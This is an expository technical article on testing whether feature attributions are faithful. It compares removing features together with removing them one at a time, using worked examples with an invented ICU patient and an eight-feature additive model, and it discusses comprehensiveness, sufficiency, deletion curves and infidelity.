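# Removing features together or one at a time when testing whether attributions are faithful

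## How removing features tests an attribution

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each part, or feature, of an input contributed to one prediction by a machine learning model. Researchers use attributions to inspect models whose workings they can't read directly, such as neural networks. An attribution can misdescribe the model, so it needs testing. A common test is to remove the features with the highest or lowest scores and measure how the prediction changes. Researchers may remove those features together or one at a time, and this choice can determine which attribution method scores best.

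### Scores and rankings

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, tested attributions for a neural network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die, using 22,988 admissions from an intensive-care database called MIMIC-III. Each admission has 32 clinical variables at each of 48 hours, which makes 1,536 features, each with its own score. For example, lactate at hour 10 and lactate at hour 11 are separate features. The network returns a probability of death and a probability of survival, and the attribution explains whichever is larger.

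An invented patient with only four readings keeps the arithmetic small. The model gives this patient a 0.80 probability of death, and an attribution method returns these scores:

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.30 |
| Blood pressure | −0.25 |
| Urea | +0.15 |
| Heart rate | +0.10 |

These scores are signed. A positive score means the reading raised the probability of the predicted class, here death, and a negative score means the reading lowered it. If the model had predicted survival, the attribution would explain the probability of survival and the signs would flip. Unsigned scores give only the strength of the influence, here 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Jang and colleagues classify most recent time series methods as unsigned.

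A removal test needs a ranking of the features, and signed scores can be ranked by signed value or by absolute value. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines the ranking as the order from largest weight to smallest. With signed scores, that order is lactate, urea, heart rate, blood pressure. Ranking by absolute value moves blood pressure up to second place. An evaluator who removes the top two features therefore removes lactate and urea under the signed ranking, but lactate and blood pressure under the absolute one. The feature ranked least important also changes, from blood pressure to heart rate. Any reported result for a signed method is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which ranking the evaluator used.

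One signed method matters more than the others here. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which compares the real input $x$ with a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image or a record full of zeros. The method moves along the straight line from baseline to input. At each point it takes the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as one feature changes slightly, and adds these rates up:

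$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{\hat y}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice 20 to 300 points along the line are enough.

Integrated gradients follows a line from the baseline to the input because a gradient taken only at the input can miss a feature's influence. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Integrated gradients covers the whole path from 0 to 2 and gives $x$ a score of 1. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction at the input and the prediction at the baseline, a property called completeness.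 For the invented patient, the four scores sum to 0.30, which fits a baseline prediction of 0.50.

Every such score is relative to its baseline, so two scores for the same feature can differ without either being a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. From the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, because only the second feature changes along the line from the baseline to the input.

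### Why evaluators remove features

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model does on a particular input, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measured both faithfulness and agreement with human annotators, which they call plausibility. On movie reviews, they compared attention weights (the weights a network places on words as it combines them) with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the input. Attention was more plausible, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a measure of overlap with the passages that annotators had marked. But LIME did better on the test of faithfulness. Removing the words it ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for attention.

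An evaluator can test an attribution by intervening on the input. If the attribution is right, erasing the features it ranks highest should change the model's output a lot, and erasing those it ranks lowest should change it little. This test does not require experts to supply the right answer, which they cannot do. As Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, people who already understood the model would not need an explanation.

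Most models need a number in every input position, so removing a feature means replacing its value. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, reviewed 26 explanation methods that rely on removal and found many different replacements. Some methods use zeros or another default, such as grey pixels or the feature's average. Others blur the image, draw a plausible value from a generative model, or average the prediction over many possible values. Jang and colleagues use zeros and averages. If a network's blood pressure input is set to zero or an average, the network still responds to it as a blood pressure reading. The evaluator therefore measures the effect of the replacement, and a different replacement might give a different result, particularly if it produces an input unlike the training data.

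Ge and colleagues describe a case in which erasure misleads even with very simple text. Two sentences differ only in the last word, which is "good" in one and "bad" in the other. The model classifies them as positive and negative, and the explanation picks out the last word both times. Erasing that word makes the sentences identical, so the model has to give them the same class, and that class determines where the explanation passes the test. If it is positive, the explanation passes on the "bad" sentence, where the prediction changes, and fails on the "good" one, where it stays the same.

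### What evaluators measure

Suppose an evaluator removes a set of features $S$. Write $x_{\setminus S}$ for the input with the features in $S$ overwritten, and $x_S$ for the input with only the features in $S$ kept and everything else overwritten. The net change is the size of the difference between the two predictions:

$$\text{net change} = \left|F_{\hat y}(x) - F_{\hat y}(x_{\setminus S})\right|$$

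DeYoung and colleagues use two related measures that keep the sign:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F_{\hat y}(x) - F_{\hat y}(x_{\setminus S})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = F_{\hat y}(x) - F_{\hat y}(x_S)$$

In both formulas, $S$ is the set of top-ranked features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when those features are removed, and evaluators treat a higher value as better. Sufficiency is the fall in probability when only those features are kept. Evaluators treat a lower value as better here, because a small fall means that those features were nearly enough for the prediction on their own. A high sufficiency score therefore means that the features were insufficient, which makes the name easy to misread.

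For the invented patient, let $S$ be lactate and urea, the top two features by signed value. Suppose the probability of death is 0.80 on the full record, 0.35 without lactate and urea, and 0.95 with lactate and urea alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15. Sufficiency is negative because the blood pressure reading had been lowering the probability of death, so the probability rose when the model had only lactate and urea. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, when removing the selected features raises the probability of the predicted class. DeYoung and colleagues consider that counter-intuitive if those features were the reason for the prediction.

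On a single input, net change is the absolute value of comprehensiveness, but their averages over many patients can differ. If the probability falls by 0.20 for one patient and rises by 0.20 for another, average comprehensiveness is zero and average net change is 0.20.

Retained accuracy looks only at the predicted class. It is the share of $N$ inputs whose predicted class stays the same after removal:

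$$\text{retained accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat y\big(x^{(n)}_{\setminus S}\big) = \hat y\big(x^{(n)}\big)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the class is unchanged and 0 otherwise, and $S$ may differ between inputs. When the evaluator has removed top-ranked features, a lower value of the measure is better. The invented patient's prediction changes from death to survival, so it is not retained. A fall from 0.80 to 0.55 would not have affected the measure, because the class would have stayed the same. Ge and colleagues report the complement, the share of predictions that flip, but they edit inputs rather than erase them.

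Despite its name, retained accuracy does not use the patients' real outcomes. Other tests use them to measure how much worse the model performs after the removal. Jang and colleagues object that this shifts the explanation from the model to the data. If a network relies on an accidental pattern that causes errors, removing the features in that pattern can improve its performance, and an attribution that correctly identified those features would then score poorly. The objection seems right to the extent that the goal is to describe the model, including its faults.

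Cross-entropy compares the probabilities of all classes before and after the removal. In its standard form, with $F_c$ for the probability of class $c$,

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\sum_{c} F_c(x)\,\log F_c(x_{\setminus S})$$

For the invented patient, the score is about 0.93 with natural logarithms. Its lowest possible value, reached when the probabilities do not change, is about 0.50 rather than zero. Jang and colleagues treat a higher score as better when the top-ranked features are removed.

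All of these measures also depend on the removal budget, the number or share of features that the evaluator removes. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues set the budget to the average length of the passages that human annotators marked. Jang and colleagues use shares such as 10% and 20%, as well as fixed counts such as 50, which is about 3% of the 1,536 numbers in a hospital record.

### Four removal procedures

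The measures don't specify how the evaluator gets from the full input to the reduced one, and the possible procedures are easy to confuse. Two more invented probabilities help distinguish them. Suppose removing lactate alone lowers the probability of death from 0.80 to 0.60, and removing urea alone lowers it from 0.80 to 0.75. Removing both lowers it to 0.35, as before.

| Procedure | Predictions to compare | Changes |
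|---|---|---|
| Remove the set at once | Full record with record lacking both | 0.45 |
| Deletion curve | Full record with record lacking lactate; full record with record lacking both | 0.20, 0.45 |
| Remove each feature alone, then restore it | Full record with record lacking lactate; full record with record lacking urea | 0.20, 0.05 |
| Remove in sequence | Full record with record lacking lactate; record lacking lactate with record lacking both | 0.20, 0.25 |

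Removing the whole set at once takes the least computation because it needs only one extra prediction per patient, regardless of the set's size. It is the usual way to compute comprehensiveness at a single budget.

A deletion curve shows the effect of removing larger and larger sets of features in rank order. DeYoung and colleagues took the idea from Samek and colleagues' work on images. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the resulting falls, so that the result doesn't depend on a single budget. Each fall is measured from the original prediction, so every point on the curve shows the effect of removing a whole set at once, even though the plot looks like a record of features being removed one by one.

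Removing each feature alone and then putting it back gives leave-one-out scores. These scores can serve as an attribution themselves, as in feature occlusion, one of the methods that Jang and colleagues compare. An evaluator can also use them to test another attribution by checking how well it correlates with them. Computing the scores for a full hospital record takes 1,536 extra predictions. Leave-one-out scores also miss the effects of features that can substitute for each other. Urea looks almost irrelevant in the example, where removing it changes the prediction by only 0.05, because the lactate reading still supports the prediction.

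In sequential removal, the evaluator leaves lactate out when removing urea and compares the new prediction with the one just before it. Urea's change is now 0.25. The model runs on the same inputs as it would for a deletion curve that removes one more feature at each step, and only the subtraction differs. Here the two changes add up to the net change of 0.45 because both lower the probability; changes in opposite directions would partly cancel. Jang and colleagues base their two scores, cumulative prediction difference and cumulative prediction preservation, on sequential removal.

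Another kind of test doesn't require removing features. Researchers generate artificial data, so that they know which features determine the correct label, and check whether the attribution gives those features high scores. In Switch-Feature, a synthetic dataset that Jang and colleagues used in their experiments, a hidden state selects one of three features at each time step, and that feature sets the probability of the label. The selected feature is treated as the correct answer at each step. But a network trained on the data may have learned a different rule, such as one that uses only one of the three features, and a faithful attribution of that network would score badly on this test.

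## Why removing features together can reward sign alignment

Jang and colleagues argue that a poor attribution can score better than a correct one when an evaluator removes features together. They consider a ranking correct if it puts the strongest influences first, whether they raise or lower the prediction. This means ranking features by absolute value, which puts blood pressure ahead of urea for the invented patient.

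An evaluator who removes the top-ranked features together measures only the net change in the prediction. If those features are strong but push in opposite directions, their effects cancel and the prediction may hardly change. Another attribution might rank weaker features highest, all pushing the same way. Their effects add up, so the net change can be larger, giving this attribution a better score even though it missed the strongest features. Jang and colleagues call this a "sign-aligning bias".

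Most of this argument is arithmetic, but its starting assumption is easier to dispute. An evaluator could reply that a test should measure the net change. Jang and colleagues themselves write that people who use explanations typically want to find the features that contributed positively. Someone with that aim would not rank a strong negative feature near the top.

Jang and colleagues illustrate the argument with two attributions. One ranks the features perfectly, but its top features push the prediction in both directions. The other ranks them poorly, but its top features all push the same way. Removing the top 50 features moves the prediction further under the poor ranking. If the evaluator instead adds up the size of the change at each removal, the perfect ranking scores higher. The example shows that such a reversal is possible, but how often it happens depends on how often the strong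 effects in real inputs oppose each other.

Jang and colleagues connect the argument to a result on the hospital data. They ranked the same integrated gradients scores by absolute value and then by signed value, removing the top 10% of points each time. Retained accuracy was 0.974 under the absolute ranking and 0.855 under the signed one, the best result in that comparison, where lower is better. They add that setting every negative score to zero, much as the image explanation method Grad-CAM does, could also produce a misleadingly good result.

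### An example with eight features

Suppose a model scores the predicted class by adding up the contributions of eight features. Four of them contribute +5, −5, +4 and −4, and the other four contribute +1 each, so the score is 4. Removing a feature sets its contribution to zero and doesn't change the others. In a neural network, one feature's effect usually depends on the rest, but in this model we know the strength of every feature.

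Ranking A orders the features by absolute value, which Jang and colleagues consider correct. Ranking B reverses that order, putting the weakest features first. Ranking C orders them by signed value. The evaluator can remove at most four features.

| Ranking | Top four features | Sum of their absolute values | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5, −5, +4, −4 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
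| B | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | +5, +4, +1, +1 | 11 | 11 | −7 |

Removing A's top four features leaves the four +1s, and the score is still 4. A's comprehensiveness is therefore zero, as if the four strongest features had no influence. Removing B's top four takes the score from 4 to 0. B also does better on sufficiency, which measures how far the score drops when only the top features are kept, so lower is better. B's top four produce a score of 4 on their own, a drop of 0, while A's top four produce a score of 0, a drop of 4.

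In an additive model like this one, comprehensiveness and sufficiency always sum to the same number, here 4, because every feature is either in the selected set or outside it. At a given budget, an attribution that does better on one must therefore do better on the other, so B's better scores on both are not two separate confirmations that B is better.

Removing the lowest-ranked features doesn't help either. An evaluator would expect removing a good attribution's bottom four features to change the score little. B's bottom four are +5, −5, +4 and −4, and removing them together doesn't change the score, so B passes. A's bottom four are the +1s, and removing them changes the score by 4.

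The amount that cancellation hides has a simple formula. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive contributions in the removed set and $N$ the sum of the negative ones with their minus signs dropped. The total strength of the set is $P + N$, but the net change is $|P - N|$, so the difference is

$$(P + N) - |P - N| = 2\min(P, N)$$

For A's top four features, $P$ and $N$ are both 9, so they cancel and the net change is 0 out of a total strength of 18. For a set containing +5, +4, −4 and +1, $P$ is 10 and $N$ is 4, so the net change is 6 out of 14.

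The measures differ in which kind of alignment they reward. Net change is 9 whether we remove −5 and −4 or +5 and +4, but comprehensiveness is −9 for the negative pair. Retained accuracy also favours positive features in this model, because removing evidence against the predicted class can't change the prediction. An attribution that ranks positive features first therefore has an advantage on both comprehensiveness and retained accuracy, which is why the signed ranking C does so well here.

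### Sufficiency below zero

C's top four features alone give a score of 11, while the full input gives 4. Sufficiency is 4 − 11 = −7, which is negative because, as with the invented patient, the features left out had been lowering the score.

C therefore beats B on this measure, which is odd because B's features reproduce the original score exactly, while C's overshoot it by 7. An evaluator who wants to know whether the selected features can account for the prediction might take the absolute value instead. C would then come last of the three, but B would still beat A, so this change would stop rewarding the overshoot without solving the problem of cancellation.

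The overshoot is much smaller when the output is a probability, which can't rise above 1. If the model converts its score $s$ into a probability with the standard formula $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, a score of 4 becomes 0.982 and a score of 11 becomes almost exactly 1. C's sufficiency is then about −0.018. The three rankings stay in the same order.

Real tests also produce negative values. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) introduced a method, now usually called Extrmask, that learns which features to keep. In tests on MIMIC-III with a 20% budget and zeros as replacements, its average sufficiency was −0.069, compared with −0.008 for integrated gradients. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported −0.066 for a related method, ContraLSP, under the same kind of test.

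These values fit the idea that both methods select features favouring the predicted class, but the replacement values may also have contributed. Enguehard normalised the clinical readings, so zero is the average over the whole dataset. If the network already expects a patient to survive, replacing most of the record with averages might raise the probability of survival whichever features remain. That could explain why even integrated gradients had a slightly negative value. It doesn't readily explain the gap between the two methods, since both used the same budget and replacement, so the features Extrmask selected do seem to have favoured the predicted class more.

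### Why a deletion curve does not solve the problem

A deletion curve might seem to avoid cancellation, but every point on it is still a net change from the original prediction. Here are the values for the eight-feature model:

| Ranking | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.25 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 8.75 |

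Under A, removing the +5 changes the score by 5. Removing the −5 next returns the score to its starting value, so the curve drops to zero even though the model's two strongest features are gone. The same happens with the +4 and −4. B's curve rises steadily and has the higher mean, although A's is higher after one removal and after three.

Someone looking at the whole curve could notice A's rises and falls and suspect cancellation. DeYoung and colleagues average the curve into one number, which hides these rises and falls.

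Another weakness of a signed average is that it depends on how ties are broken. The +5 and −5 are equally strong, so a ranking by absolute value can put either one first. If it puts the negative feature first in both pairs, comprehensiveness is −5, 0, −4 and 0, and the mean falls from 2.25 to −2.25, even though the quality of the attribution hasn't changed. Net change avoids this problem, but B still scores higher than A.

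Sequential removal would use the same predictions but count the fall from 4 to −1 and the return to 4 as two changes of 5.

### When cancellation has no effect

In an additive model, if every feature pushes the output in the same direction, no effects cancel and the net change from removing any set equals the set's total strength, so the correct ranking gets the highest possible result at every budget. For a single budget, it is enough that the strongest features that fit within it share a sign. No other set of the same size can then have a larger net change, because none has a larger total strength.

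Removing only one feature also avoids the problem for net change. No other removed feature can cancel its effect, so A scores 5 and B scores 1. Comprehensiveness can still mislead here, because if A ranks the −5 feature first, it scores −5, below B's +1.

Cancellation can also lower the correct ranking's score without putting it behind a bad one. If the −5 in the example were another +5, A's top four would be +5, +5, +4 and −4, for a net change of 10, which beats B's 4. The signed ranking would still do better than A, with a net change of 15, because it would replace the −4 with a +1.

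An evaluator usually can't tell in advance whether a real input meets any of these conditions. A 10% budget on a full hospital record means removing about 154 readings, and the strongest 154 may not all change the output in the same direction. The evaluator can't use the formula for the hidden amount to check either, because $P$ and $N$ are fixed only in an additive model. In a neural network, removing one reading can change the size or even the direction of another reading's effect.

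### Methods that learn which features to keep

Cancellation may also affect how some attribution methods choose features. Extrmask and ContraLSP learn a mask that gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the feature as it is and 0 replaces it entirely. During training, these methods adjust the whole mask and check the resulting prediction, so they also measure only joint effects.

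Enguehard traces this approach to two training procedures that Fong and Vedaldi proposed for images. In the preservation game, the mask should retain as little of the input as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original. In the deletion game, the mask should remove as little as possible while lowering the predicted class's score as much as possible.

Extrmask uses the preservation game. For an input $x$, a mask $m$ and a small neural network $\mathrm{NN}$ that supplies the replacement values, the masked input is

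$$\Phi(x, m) = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \mathrm{NN}(x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the values feature by feature. Training then minimises

$$\lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert \mathrm{NN}(x) \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(F(x), F(\Phi(x, m))\big)$$

The first term penalizes keeping features. The second keeps the replacement values close to zero so that the small network can't copy the original input. The third measures how far the new prediction is from the old one. No term refers to the signs of the features' effects or requires the strongest features to have the largest mask values.

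Suppose that in the eight-feature model the replacements are zeros and the mask must keep exactly four features. Of the 70 possible choices, only the four +1s leave the score at 4. The preservation game would therefore keep B's top four, the weakest features in the model, and drop all the strong ones. Dynamask, an earlier method that Enguehard builds on, fixes the share of the input to keep in roughly this way.

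Extrmask doesn't fix the number of features to keep, but adds a penalty for each one it keeps. If it had to keep or drop each feature whole, it could reproduce the score with the smallest penalty by keeping only the +4. Because it can keep part of a feature, it can lower the penalty further by keeping 80% of the +5 instead. In both solutions, the −5 and −4 get a mask value of zero. Keeping two features that cancel each other adds twice the penalty of keeping one and doesn't change the prediction, so training favors dropping both.

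The weight $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of that pressure. Enguehard tested several weights on synthetic data for which the relevant features were known. With $\lambda_2$ at 1, raising $\lambda_1$ from 1 to 10 reduced a measure of recall, the share of relevant features that the mask finds, from 0.75 to 0.16. With very low weights, the mask kept many irrelevant features. The experiment didn't separate positive from negative effects, so we can't determine from it whether the mask dropped opposing features first.

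Switching to the deletion game may not help. The original version lowers the predicted class's score as far as possible, which in the example means removing C's top four. Enguehard found that kind of goal hard to train and instead aimed for the network's prediction on an input of zeros. In the example that prediction is 0, and a budget of four can reach it only by removing the four +1s. On the synthetic data, this version raised recall from 0.781 to 0.863 but cut precision, the share of selected features that are relevant, from 0.885 to 0.346.

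ContraLSP also uses the preservation game. Over $N$ inputs, Liu and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x), F(\Phi(x, m))\big) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{R}(x_i, m_i) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cntr}}(x_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ approximates the number of features kept, and the method pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. The last term moves the replacement values towards samples from a dissimilar group and away from similar samples. If the replacements resemble another class, dropping a feature that supported the prediction would change the prediction more, so the mask would be more likely to keep that feature. But Liu and colleagues form the groups without class labels, so the replacements won't necessarily resemble another class.

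Both objectives make it plausible that the learned masks drop strong opposing features, but they don't fully explain the negative sufficiency. Cross-entropy between two sets of probabilities is lowest when they match, so an overshoot like C's should raise the loss during training. If the implementation instead compared the new prediction only with the predicted class label, an overshoot would lower the loss. The test may also contribute to the negative sufficiency, because it replaces removed features with zeros, while training used learned replacements.

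Jang and colleagues go further and conclude from their two step-by-step scores that these methods tend to give zero importance to features with negative effects. Enguehard acknowledges the more limited problem that Extrmask doesn't show whether an important feature raised or lowered the prediction. A method could have that limitation and still give large scores to features of both kinds. To test the stronger claim directly, a researcher could remove features one at a time and check whether those that lower the prediction get smaller mask values than equally strong ones that raise it.

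The usual tests also resemble what these methods are trained to do. Both sufficiency and the preservation game keep a selected set of features and check the joint prediction. Extrmask and ContraLSP can be expected to do well on sufficiency, so their success is weaker evidence of faithfulness than success on a less similar test would be.

### Whether researchers still remove features together

Two papers that appeared after *TIMING* still use joint removal, although two papers are too few to show how common it is across the field. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present the TimeX++ method in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* and test its attributions on five real datasets by overwriting the top 10% of features at once. In PAM, a dataset of wearable-sensor readings, each input has 600 time steps and 17 channels, so overwriting 10% means replacing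 1,020 values together.

Zheng and colleagues also remove growing shares of the lowest-ranked features and check how well the classifier still separates the classes. On Epilepsy, a dataset of brain recordings, the classifier's performance did not fall as they removed more, which they take as a sign that TimeX++ had kept the salient features. That may be right, but ranking B would pass a similar test even though its lowest-ranked features are the strongest in the model. Evidence that the removed features had little effect individually would make the result more convincing.

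Li and Padman (2025), in *Chain-of-Influence*, test a clinical prediction network that produces its own importance scores. They mask the one, three or five features with the highest, middle or lowest scores and record the absolute change in the logit, the model's output before it is converted to a probability. In a dataset of 1,422 patients with chronic kidney disease, masking one feature changed the logit by an average of 0.51 for the highest-scoring feature, 0.21 for a middle-scoring feature and 0.11 for the lowest-scoring feature. Masking five features at a time changed it by 1.43, 0.63 and 0.31, respectively.

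The single-feature results support the ranking more reliably because no second feature can cancel the first. But each feature is one clinical variable across all eight of a patient's visits, so an early reading could still offset a later one. This problem is larger in a second test, where masking one visit masks all 38 variables recorded at it.

Removing the top five features together changed the logit less than three times as much as removing the top one alone. The lower-ranked features may be weaker, or they may partly duplicate the first one. Some may also affect the logit in the opposite direction. The joint result doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

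## When cancellation is the correct result

The cancellation argument assumes that a correct attribution ranks features by the strength of their influence, whether they raise or lower the prediction. Some people want that ranking, but others want to know which features support a prediction, or how removing certain features would change it. For them, a net change near zero can be the correct result.

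### Three claims an attribution can make

Suppose an attribution for the eight-feature model ranks the +5 feature highest. A reader could take this to mean that the feature helped raise the predicted class's score, or that the model responds strongly to the feature in one direction or the other. The reader could also take it as a prediction that removing the feature will lower the class's score by 5, and that removing any set of features will lower it by the sum of their attributions.

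If the claim is about support, the signed ranking C is correct. Removing its top four features lowers the score by 11, and no other four features would lower it more. All four raise the score because the evaluator asked for features that support it. If an attribution wrongly listed the −5 feature as support, removing that feature with the others would lower the score by less, and the attribution's lower result would be correct.

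If the claim is about strength, ranking A is correct and cancellation is a defect in the test. Subhash and colleagues describe a scientist who is studying a model of protein interactions and may prefer a list with some irrelevant features to one that misses an important one. That scientist would want to know about the −5 feature, which joint removal can hide.

A feature's strength can mean how much the output changes per unit of the feature, or how much the feature contributes to the output in total. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar adds \$10 in the second investment and \$1.05 in the first. But if the person has put \$100,000 into the first and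 \$1,000 into the second, the first accounts for \$105,000 of the total and the second for \$10,000. Removal tests measure these total contributions, so an attribution made of raw gradients can do badly on them even when the gradients are correct.

If the scores are meant to predict how the output changes when features are removed, then positive and negative scores should cancel when those features are removed together. The scores +5, −5, +4 and −4 sum to zero, so removing all four features shouldn't change the output, and it doesn't. The resulting comprehensiveness of zero counted against ranking A, but it confirms the signed scores that the ranking was based on.

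### Testing support and opposition separately

If the attributions are signed, an evaluator can remove the supporting features in one test and the opposing features in another. In the eight-feature model, removing the +5 and +4 lowers the score from 4 to −5, and removing the −5 and −4 raises it from 4 to 13. The effects don't cancel in either test, and the two tests together identify all four strong features.

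This approach is older than *TIMING*. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) has a test called "remove negative", in which removing the features that lowered the output most should raise it. It has a separate test for rankings by absolute value, "remove absolute", which checks whether the model's performance gets worse. Opposing effects could still cancel on a single patient, but they would have to cancel on most patients to prevent a drop in performance. But measuring performance requires the patients' real outcomes, a requirement Jang and colleagues object to.

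Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, use separate tests for time series. TimeSliver is a neural network that gives each time point two scores, one for how far it pushes the prediction towards the predicted class and one for how far it pushes it away. The test of the positive scores has four steps:

1. Rank the time points by positive score and keep the top few per cent.
2. Set all other time points to zero, in both the training data and the test data.
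3. Train a new network on what remains and record its accuracy.
4. Keep a larger share and repeat.

The result is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features kept. Pandey and colleagues train networks of four designs and average the results, because accuracy after masking can depend on the network.

On brain recordings labelled by sleep stage, the area over the first 20% was 14.52 for TimeSliver, 14.24 for integrated gradients and 9.33 for random scores. The highest possible area is 20, so the average accuracies were about 73%, 71% and 47%. On animal sounds, the area was 11.35 for TimeSliver and 8.34 for integrated gradients, which was below the 9.06 for random scores.

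Retraining changes what the test measures, because a new network can do well if the kept points contain information about the class, even if the original network ignored them. The new network could also learn the class from the positions of the zeros. Pandey and colleagues choose which points to keep using scores for the predicted class, so the pattern of kept points can differ between classes. Accuracy on the brain recordings fell sharply once no points were masked, which they attribute to segments that count against the prediction, but losing an informative pattern of zeros could produce the same fall.

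Pandey and colleagues describe no retraining for the test of the negative scores. They mask the 2% or 5% of time points with the largest negative scores and measure the change in the predicted class's logit, which should rise. These are the results for 2%:

| Method | Brain recordings | Animal sounds | Machine faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSliver | +0.26 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.16 | −0.12 | +0.02 |
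| Random | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.04 |

TimeSliver has the largest rise on the brain recordings, but the standard deviations are about 0.2, so its lead over integrated gradients is uncertain. On the other two datasets, the changes are close to zero or negative. Pandey and colleagues conclude that most inputs in these datasets have no time points that count against the prediction. If so, cancellation would rarely affect a removal test on them.

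Another possibility is that setting points to zero lowers the logit in itself, which could hide a small rise. Masking random points lowered the logit on all three datasets. On the animal sounds, masking TimeSliver's negative points lowered it by 0.18 less than masking random ones, although the standard deviations are again larger than the difference.

Separate tests work best for methods that return signed scores. An unsigned method has no list of opposing features, so its result on the negative test depends on how the evaluator makes one. The evaluator can't use the lowest-scoring features, because a low unsigned score means weak influence.

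TimeSliver has a step that separates positive from negative contributions. When Pandey and colleagues replaced it with an absolute value, so that opposite contributions of the same size counted equally, their measure of explainability fell by 13%.

### Testing the scores as a forecast

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a measure that compares the change an attribution predicts with the change that occurs. They call it infidelity, and lower is better:

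$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, F, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi - (F(x) - F(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

$\Phi$ is the list of scores, $I$ is a change to the input that the evaluator draws from a chosen distribution, and $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over those changes. The term $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the sum of each feature's score multiplied by the amount the evaluator subtracts from that feature, so a score is an effect per unit of input. To compare a score with an attribution that already gives whole contributions, such as integrated gradients, the evaluator has to multiply the score by the difference between the input and the replacement value.

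For removal the formula becomes simpler. Let $\phi_i$ be feature $i$'s whole contribution. Infidelity is then the average over removed sets $S$ of

$$\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - \big(F(x) - F(x_{\setminus S})\big)\Big)^2$$

The eight-feature model only adds up contributions, so forecasts based on the exact signed scores are right for all 255 non-empty sets of features. Removing the +5 feature alone lowers the model's score by 5, and removing the +5 and −5 features together leaves it unchanged, both as forecast.

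Other attributions of the same model do worse. The table gives their infidelity when the evaluator removes one feature at a time, and when it removes each feature independently with probability 1/2. The last column gives the correlation between the forecast and actual changes, which is the same for any fixed number of removed features from one to seven.

| Attribution | One at a time | Coin toss | Correlation |
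|---|---|---|---|
| Exact signed scores | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact scores, doubled | 10.75 | 25.5 | 1 |
| 1 for each +1 feature, 0 for the rest | 10.25 | 20.5 | 0.15 |
| Exact strengths without signs | 20.5 | 122 | −0.15 |

The attribution in the third row misses all four strong features. Its scores still add up to the model's output of 4, so it satisfies completeness. It also correctly predicts no change when the evaluator removes all four strong features, and a fall of 4 when the evaluator removes the four weak ones. It fails only when the evaluator removes some of the strong features without the ones that offset them. An infidelity test therefore needs to remove a variety of feature sets, and removing features one at a time is enough to expose the error here.

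The last row has the correct strength for every feature but gets the worst result, because its scores imply that removing the −5 feature lowers the score by 5, when removing it raises the score by 5. Infidelity is therefore a poor test for an unsigned method, whose scores don't indicate direction. It also penalises the doubled scores, which rank the features correctly but have the wrong scale. An evaluator who cares only about the ranking would not want that penalty.

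In a neural network, an attribution usually can't predict the effect of every removal. For the invented patient, the probability of death fell by 0.20 when lactate was removed, 0.05 when urea was removed and 0.45 when both were. Scores of 0.20 for lactate and 0.05 for urea predict the single removals exactly, but they predict a drop of only 0.25 for the pair. If all three removals count equally, the best compromise is about 0.27 for lactate and 0.12 for urea, which is off by about 0.07 for each removal.

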